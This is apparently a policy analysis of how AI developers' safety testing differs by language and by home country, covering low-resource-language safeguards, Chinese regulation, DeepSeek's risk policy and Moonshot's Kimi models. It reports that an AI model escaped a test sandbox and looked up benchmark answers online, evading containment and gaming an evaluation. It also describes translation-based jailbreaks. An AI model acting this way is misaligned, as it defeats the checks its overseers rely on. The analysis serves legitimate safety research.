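Meta's plans for its AI characters follow the pattern in the invented example more closely. In October 2025, after the scandal over its chatbots and children, Meta announced new parental controls that would start in English in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Those countries put Meta under a lot of pressure over child safety, but they are also the obvious places to start with an English-language feature. Meta later decided to suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide. Parental controls need translation and support in each language,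 whereas switching a feature off takes about the same effort in any of them.

### Safeguards that work less well in some languages

Models learn to refuse dangerous requests mostly from examples in English and a few other widely used languages. This training carries over only partly to low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing models. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that safeguards are significantly weaker in these languages. In one of the earliest of those studies, from 2023, harmful requests translated into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

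People can also come to harm without trying to bypass a model's safeguards. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. When people asked in Hausa, which tens of millions of West Africans speak, the model presented toxic local products as safe. A developer that tests a model only with questions translated from English is unlikely to find this fault, because the English questions wouldn't mention those products.

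The size of the problem in current models is harder to judge because many of the review's figures come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and newer models understand more languages. Still, the pattern is consistent across many studies and several developers, so it is stronger evidence than a single scandal at one company.

### An audit of Hausa, Swahili and French

A developer can't easily test a safeguard in a language that lacks suitable test questions. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) examines 20 public datasets that developers and researchers can use for such tests in Hausa, Swahili and French. The researchers checked each language separately, because a dataset that covers many languages may be far better in some than in others. The table shows some of their findings from August 2026.

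| | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm categories with original text in the language, out of six | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-harm | No data | Adapted from another language | Original text |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted from another language | Original text |
| Misinformation | Translated or machine-written | Original text | Translated only |

Testing with text originally written in the language matters most for subjects that people discuss indirectly. A Hausa speaker thinking about suicide may use an expression that has no English equivalent, and a test translated from English won't show whether the model recognises it.

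Large totals can hide gaps in coverage of less-watched languages. One project used the same procedure for ten African languages and set a minimum translation quality score of 70. The researchers released its Hausa policy documents even though they scored 66, compared with 93 for the Swahili ones. A single native speaker had checked 20 samples in each language. The paper for another dataset described 986 Hausa questions, but only 300 were available.

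According to Onuoha and colleagues, developers often state in safety reports that they evaluated a model in a dozen or more languages, and readers assume these evaluations are about as rigorous as the English one. The statement can be true even if the evidence for one language is a few hundred machine-translated questions. Reports can also mix up ability and safety. OpenAI's GPT-5 report gives scores on a general-knowledge exam in about a dozen languages, including Yoruba, but a model can answer exam questions in Yoruba and still fail to refuse a dangerous request in that language.

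The audit covers only public datasets, so it may understate the testing done by a company with much better private ones. Such a company could easily say in its safety reports how many questions it used in each language, who wrote them and how often the model failed. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it tested the model in Hausa.

### Did developers fix only what researchers had measured?

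The audit also compares tests from different years. Researchers found that a model from 2023 gave unsafe responses to about 83% of harmful requests in Swahili. When Marx and Dunaiski repeated the test with newer models in 2026, developers had largely fixed that weakness for single requests. But in longer conversations, models still gave harmful responses between 42% and 71% of the time, depending on the model and language. Onuoha and colleagues conclude that developers appear to have fixed the easily measured weakness but left the one in longer conversations largely open.

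One would expect this if scrutiny directs safety work, since the Swahili figure was public and anyone could check whether it had improved. The improvements after the Gender Shades audit followed a similar pattern.

But there are other explanations. A model that understands Swahili better will recognise more harmful requests whether or not its developer has read the study. Long conversations are also harder to guard than single requests in any language, so the high failure rates show a language gap only to the extent that English conversations fail less often. Marx and Dunaiski also found that translation quality explained most of the remaining variation between languages, so some of the apparent differences in safety may come from the tests themselves. The pattern suggests that publicity caused the repair, but showing this would take evidence from inside a developer.

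### Neglect, cost or design

Lack of data explains much of the language gap, though not all of it. Local attention can produce test data even for a language that is less widely used online. Swahili has original data on misinformation because researchers built a collection around an election in Kenya, while French has none despite its wider use online.

Cost is a weaker excuse for the largest developers. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues includes a safety filter that researchers trained on only 1,000 examples, and a Hindi project in which 40,000 carefully selected examples worked as well as 200,000 unselected ones. Other teams improved safeguards by adjusting a small part of a model without retraining it. These methods may work less well on the largest models. New languages would still need native speakers to check the results, but a company that spends as much on computing as Anthropic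 does could afford to hire many of them.

Developers save money by having one model grade another's answers, but this works badly in some languages, which makes testing in them more expensive than it looks. Kenya's AI safety institute contributed Swahili material to an international exercise that tested AI agents for fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The automated grades differed most from human ones in Swahili, Hindi and Telugu. By pooling the work, the governments involved could share the cost of tests that a developer might not pay for in each country separately. The exercise did not cover self-harm, hate speech or the other categories in the audit.

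Most likely, then, developers could close much of the language gap but have put other work first. These languages also bring in little revenue, so the gap alone can't show how much of the neglect comes from weak scrutiny.

A developer can also neglect safety in every country. Vergnolle cites a report that the team responsible for preventing major harms from Grok had two or three members for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year. A company with so few safety staff will leave users exposed in Paris and New York as well as in Jakarta.

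Vergnolle believes that the company deliberately removed safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She also links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, of encouraging the controversy to inflate X's value. If this suspicion is correct, it would suggest that the company wanted more attention, rather than that it was taking advantage of places where nobody was looking.

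X's statement shows that the company deliberately gave some countries a safeguard and withheld it from others. But nobody has shown that a developer chose to test less, or to release a riskier product, in a country because it expected no one there to notice. Proof would probably have to come from internal documents, such as a launch plan that ranks countries by the risk of bad publicity.

Even without such documents, researchers could learn more by comparing languages that have similar amounts of digital text but very different regulators. For example, they could compare Maltese and Irish, which are official EU languages with few speakers, with African and Asian languages that have equally little data. If models refused dangerous requests more reliably in Maltese and Irish, regulation or the wealth of the market would be a plausible reason. If models did equally badly in all these languages,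 scarce data would be the better explanation.

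## Whether developers based under weaker scrutiny test less

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 grades don't fit the prediction that scrutiny at home leads developers from closely regulated countries to test more than others. One company each from the United States (xAI), China (DeepSeek) and Europe (Mistral) failed. Mistral came last, although the European Union regulates frontier models most strictly.

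The five American companies averaged 1.78 points and the three Chinese companies averaged 0.74. The American group includes Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by Google. But Anthropic and xAI, both American, are 2.01 points apart, almost twice the gap between the two averages, so a company's home country explains only part of its grade.

### What China requires before release

Chinese developers face more scrutiny than American ones in some respects. Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. No US federal law requires anything similar. A regulator that can keep a product off the market has more power over a developer than one that can fine it $1 million.

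The required tests mostly concern a chatbot's answers. A technical standard from February 2024, since replaced by a similar national one, lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It can refuse no more than 5% of a set of ordinary ones, so a developer can't pass by making it refuse everything.

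The 31 risks do not include a model helping to design a pathogen or escaping its developer's control. Political content is a much higher priority, and HRIC (2026), a human rights group, describes China's political and ideological controls on generative AI as extensive.

The 2023 rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company that publishes a model's weights publicly can reach users abroad without registering a service there. Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

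State researchers do test for some misuse. In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, released results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT rated one model a controllable risk, three low and nine medium, which leaves two in a higher class. But CAICT has kept most of its reported results anonymous, so a developer with a bad result loses little business, as with NewsGuard's anonymous chatbot scores.

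CAICT has also published less on loss of control than one would expect from its list of topics. Its benchmark once included an "appeal for power" category, but the May 2025 update covered only hallucination, meaning made-up answers (ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*).

### Whether companies prepare for the risks their regulator watches

*AI Safety in China #24*, from the Beijing AI safety research organization Concordia AI, reports that CAICT compared Chinese and foreign tests and found that foreign ones tend to emphasize frontier risks and malicious use, while Chinese ones focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. If developers prepare for the tests they will face, Chinese companies should do better on everyday content than on dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's grades by subject show this pattern.

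| Company | Home | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | US | D+ | D- | C- |
| xAI | US | D- | F | D |
| Z.ai | China | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | F | C- | D- |
| DeepSeek | China | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

"Risk assessment" covers tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of outside testers. "Current harms" includes standard tests of how models handle harmful requests. All three Chinese companies scored higher on current harms than on risk assessment, while four of the five American companies scored lower. Z.ai and Alibaba scored higher than Meta on current harms. The institute attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to their own safety leadership.

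The comparison is less reliable because the grade for current harms also reflects accidents, privacy and military use. American developers have had more publicized lawsuits and military disputes than Chinese developers, which could have lowered their grades even if their models behaved just as well.

A better test is whether companies change when the regulator's concerns change. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes a regulator that has been slow to add binding laws and relies instead on yearly updates to a standards body's framework. The regulator drew attention to loss of control and biological risks in September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. DeepSeek published a policy covering both within three months.

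### Was DeepSeek writing for Beijing or Brussels?

The July index found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had not published safety frameworks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that in 2025 none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of domestic pledges.

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks (Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*). It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. As Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, the company will place each new model in one of three tiers for each risk by comparing it with existing models:

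| Tier | Capability in that area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Further risk analysis, safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below DeepSeek's limit |

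The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. DeepSeek says that when it plans to release a model openly, it will test the model without the filters that protect its own chatbot. This is the right way to test an open model, because those filters don't come with the download.

The policy's wording suggests that DeepSeek may not have written it mainly for Beijing. "Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for the dangers of the most powerful models, and DeepSeek's four areas closely match those in the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI used nearly the same four in the framework it wrote for the Code and California's law. DeepSeek may have wanted to satisfy European officials, respond to its own regulator, or follow common practice. The policy is a promise, and DeepSeek has not shown that it tests more than before.

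The tiers also have a weakness because they are based on how a model compares with its rivals instead of a fixed level of danger. Once any company publishes the weights of a stronger model, a DeepSeek model can drop to a lower tier without becoming any less dangerous. The pause promises that depend on competitors' behavior have the same weakness.

Alibaba and Z.ai have published less on dangerous capabilities, but reviewers for the index credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to act against people's intentions. They found Z.ai more open overall than its Chinese peers and noted that it had some safeguards for internal use. Concordia AI says Z.ai later released GLM-5.3 in stages, which can give a developer time to find problems before everyone has the model.

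### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The clearest Chinese example of safety investment is Moonshot, a Beijing developer that the index didn't grade. In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from the model's training data and training tasks. It also tested a similar version trained with that material left in. Constantin (2026) reports the scores on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

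| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The scores are consistent with that motive, since the model would have outscored DeepSeek's without the cuts but scored lower than DeepSeek's as released.

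Moonshot made a real but limited sacrifice, giving up 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement over K3, or about a sixth. The released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and outsiders can modify the weights and try to train the missing skills back in. The cuts also seem to have done little commercial harm, since the model scored 65.7% on a coding test, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

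A week before the release, China proposed export controls that, AsiaOne reports, would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that help find software flaws. Moonshot could hardly have filtered its data and retrained the model in a week, so the published draft probably didn't cause the decision, though the company may have known that rules were coming. It is also unclear how far safety motivated the government. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, one expert said the earlier talk of export controls might reflect worry about dangerous AI or about losing technology to foreigners.

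Foreign scrutiny had begun earlier, in July, when the British and American governments' AI testing institutes found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). That month the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and in August K3 escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Any of this could have influenced Moonshot. If the foreign tests did, the strictness of its home regulator is a poor measure of the scrutiny the company was under.

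### Mistral and its rivals under European law

Where a developer is based matters even less in Europe, because the AI Act applies to any company that sells a model there. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the same duties as Mistral for comparable models, yet Mistral scored 0.33 and the other three scored at least 2.01. Something besides the law must explain the difference.

The timing also makes this a weak test of European regulation. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, two months before the Commission could fine anyone under the rules for these models. Mistral might also have sent the AI Office safety documents the reviewers never saw. Mistral also scored poorly in the 2025 transparency index, although Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU's Code tended to score slightly higher than other companies.

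Secrecy explains only part of Mistral's grade. The reviewers also criticized its models' weak results on safety benchmarks, which don't depend on what the company publishes. They said its leaders consistently downplayed frontier risk and sometimes dismissed it.

Mistral may also have been treated more leniently at home than the AI laws there would suggest. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France joined Germany and Italy in arguing for self-regulation of foundation models. A government that wants a national champion in AI has a reason to go easy on it, so a developer can be subject to strict laws without facing strict scrutiny.

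### xAI and its American rivals

xAI is a harder case for the claim that attention improves safety. It operates under the same American laws as Anthropic and OpenAI, and Grok has had as much hostile coverage as any chatbot. Yet xAI's grade fell from D to F. The index's reviewers found no data on whether its models could automate AI research, a gap that its better-graded rivals had at least partly filled.

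Differences in outside attention can't explain why xAI did so much worse than Anthropic. Scrutiny may still have had some effect, since xAI might have done even less without it and the Grok scandals led to some restrictions.

### Other explanations for the differences

Company size explains little of the difference in scores. Alibaba, one of the largest technology companies in the world, scored 0.87, while Z.ai, which CAISI says was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, scored 0.88. Meta, far richer than either, got only a D+. A small company may be unable to afford extensive testing, but having the money doesn't ensure that a company will do it.

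A developer whose models are well behind the frontier has a better reason to test less. In the British and American tests, K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious kind of exploit, in any of 41 attempts, while the best models succeeded in 20 of 41 on average. On a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

That excuse is getting weaker, because K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts and K3.1 Pro is much more capable. It also can't explain xAI's grade, since xAI competes at the frontier.

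Open release changes what safety work a company can do. Anthropic can monitor its users and block an account, but Moonshot can't do either once someone has downloaded Kimi. An open developer has to put more effort into the model itself, for example by filtering the training data. Mistral's complaint that the index penalizes open release has some merit, since a grader who looks mainly for monitoring and filters could miss some of this work. But testing for dangerous capabilities before release matters more for an open model because nobody can recall it, so a low grade for skipping those tests is fair.

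Leaders' beliefs probably matter more than size. In Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, says Chinese developers focus less on when AI will match people at everything and more on practical applications. That would make them less likely to pay for tests of loss of control. Tse doesn't think they are indifferent to safety, and argues in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that Washington uses a false picture of China to excuse its own race to build AI. Beliefs don't always lead to spending, though. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, has warned for more than a decade that AI could threaten humanity.

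The Chinese scores may also be lower because only one of the index's seven reviewers works in China, and the others may know less about what companies publish in Chinese. But Z.ai had a chance to point out anything the reviewers had missed when it answered the institute's survey, and it still got an F for risk assessment. Wan and colleagues placed DeepSeek and Alibaba in the middle of their ranking, above Mistral and xAI, so graders outside China don't always put Chinese developers last.

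Scores differed more by whether a company answered the survey than by its nationality. The five companies that responded averaged 1.83 points, and the other four averaged 0.58. Responding may have raised their scores by giving reviewers more evidence, or companies that already cared about safety may have been more willing to respond.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would match companies by capability and by how they release their models. Moonshot should be compared with a developer of open models that are about as good at coding, not with Anthropic. The comparison would also need several companies from each place. Mistral is the only European company in the index, so readers can't tell whether its failure is typical of European developers or specific to Mistral.

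Testers should examine the models themselves, with the same safeguards switched on, in both English and the developer's main language. The British and American tests of K3 can't be used to compare safeguards because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. Concordia AI's platform tracks models from 15 developers in several countries for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks (*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*). Repeated tests of this kind could show whether models from one country are becoming safer.

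The graders should also come from more than one country, because governments test for what concerns them. CAISI's evaluation of an earlier Kimi model included a score for how closely the answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's line. That score is useful to an American buyer, but it doesn't measure whether Moonshot tested for dangerous capabilities.

Changes in the law would allow a stronger test than any ranking. If China's export controls take effect and cover hacking but not biology, researchers could compare Chinese developers' work on both risks over time with that of similar developers abroad. If precautions increased only for hacking and only in China, that would be good evidence that Chinese regulation caused the increase.
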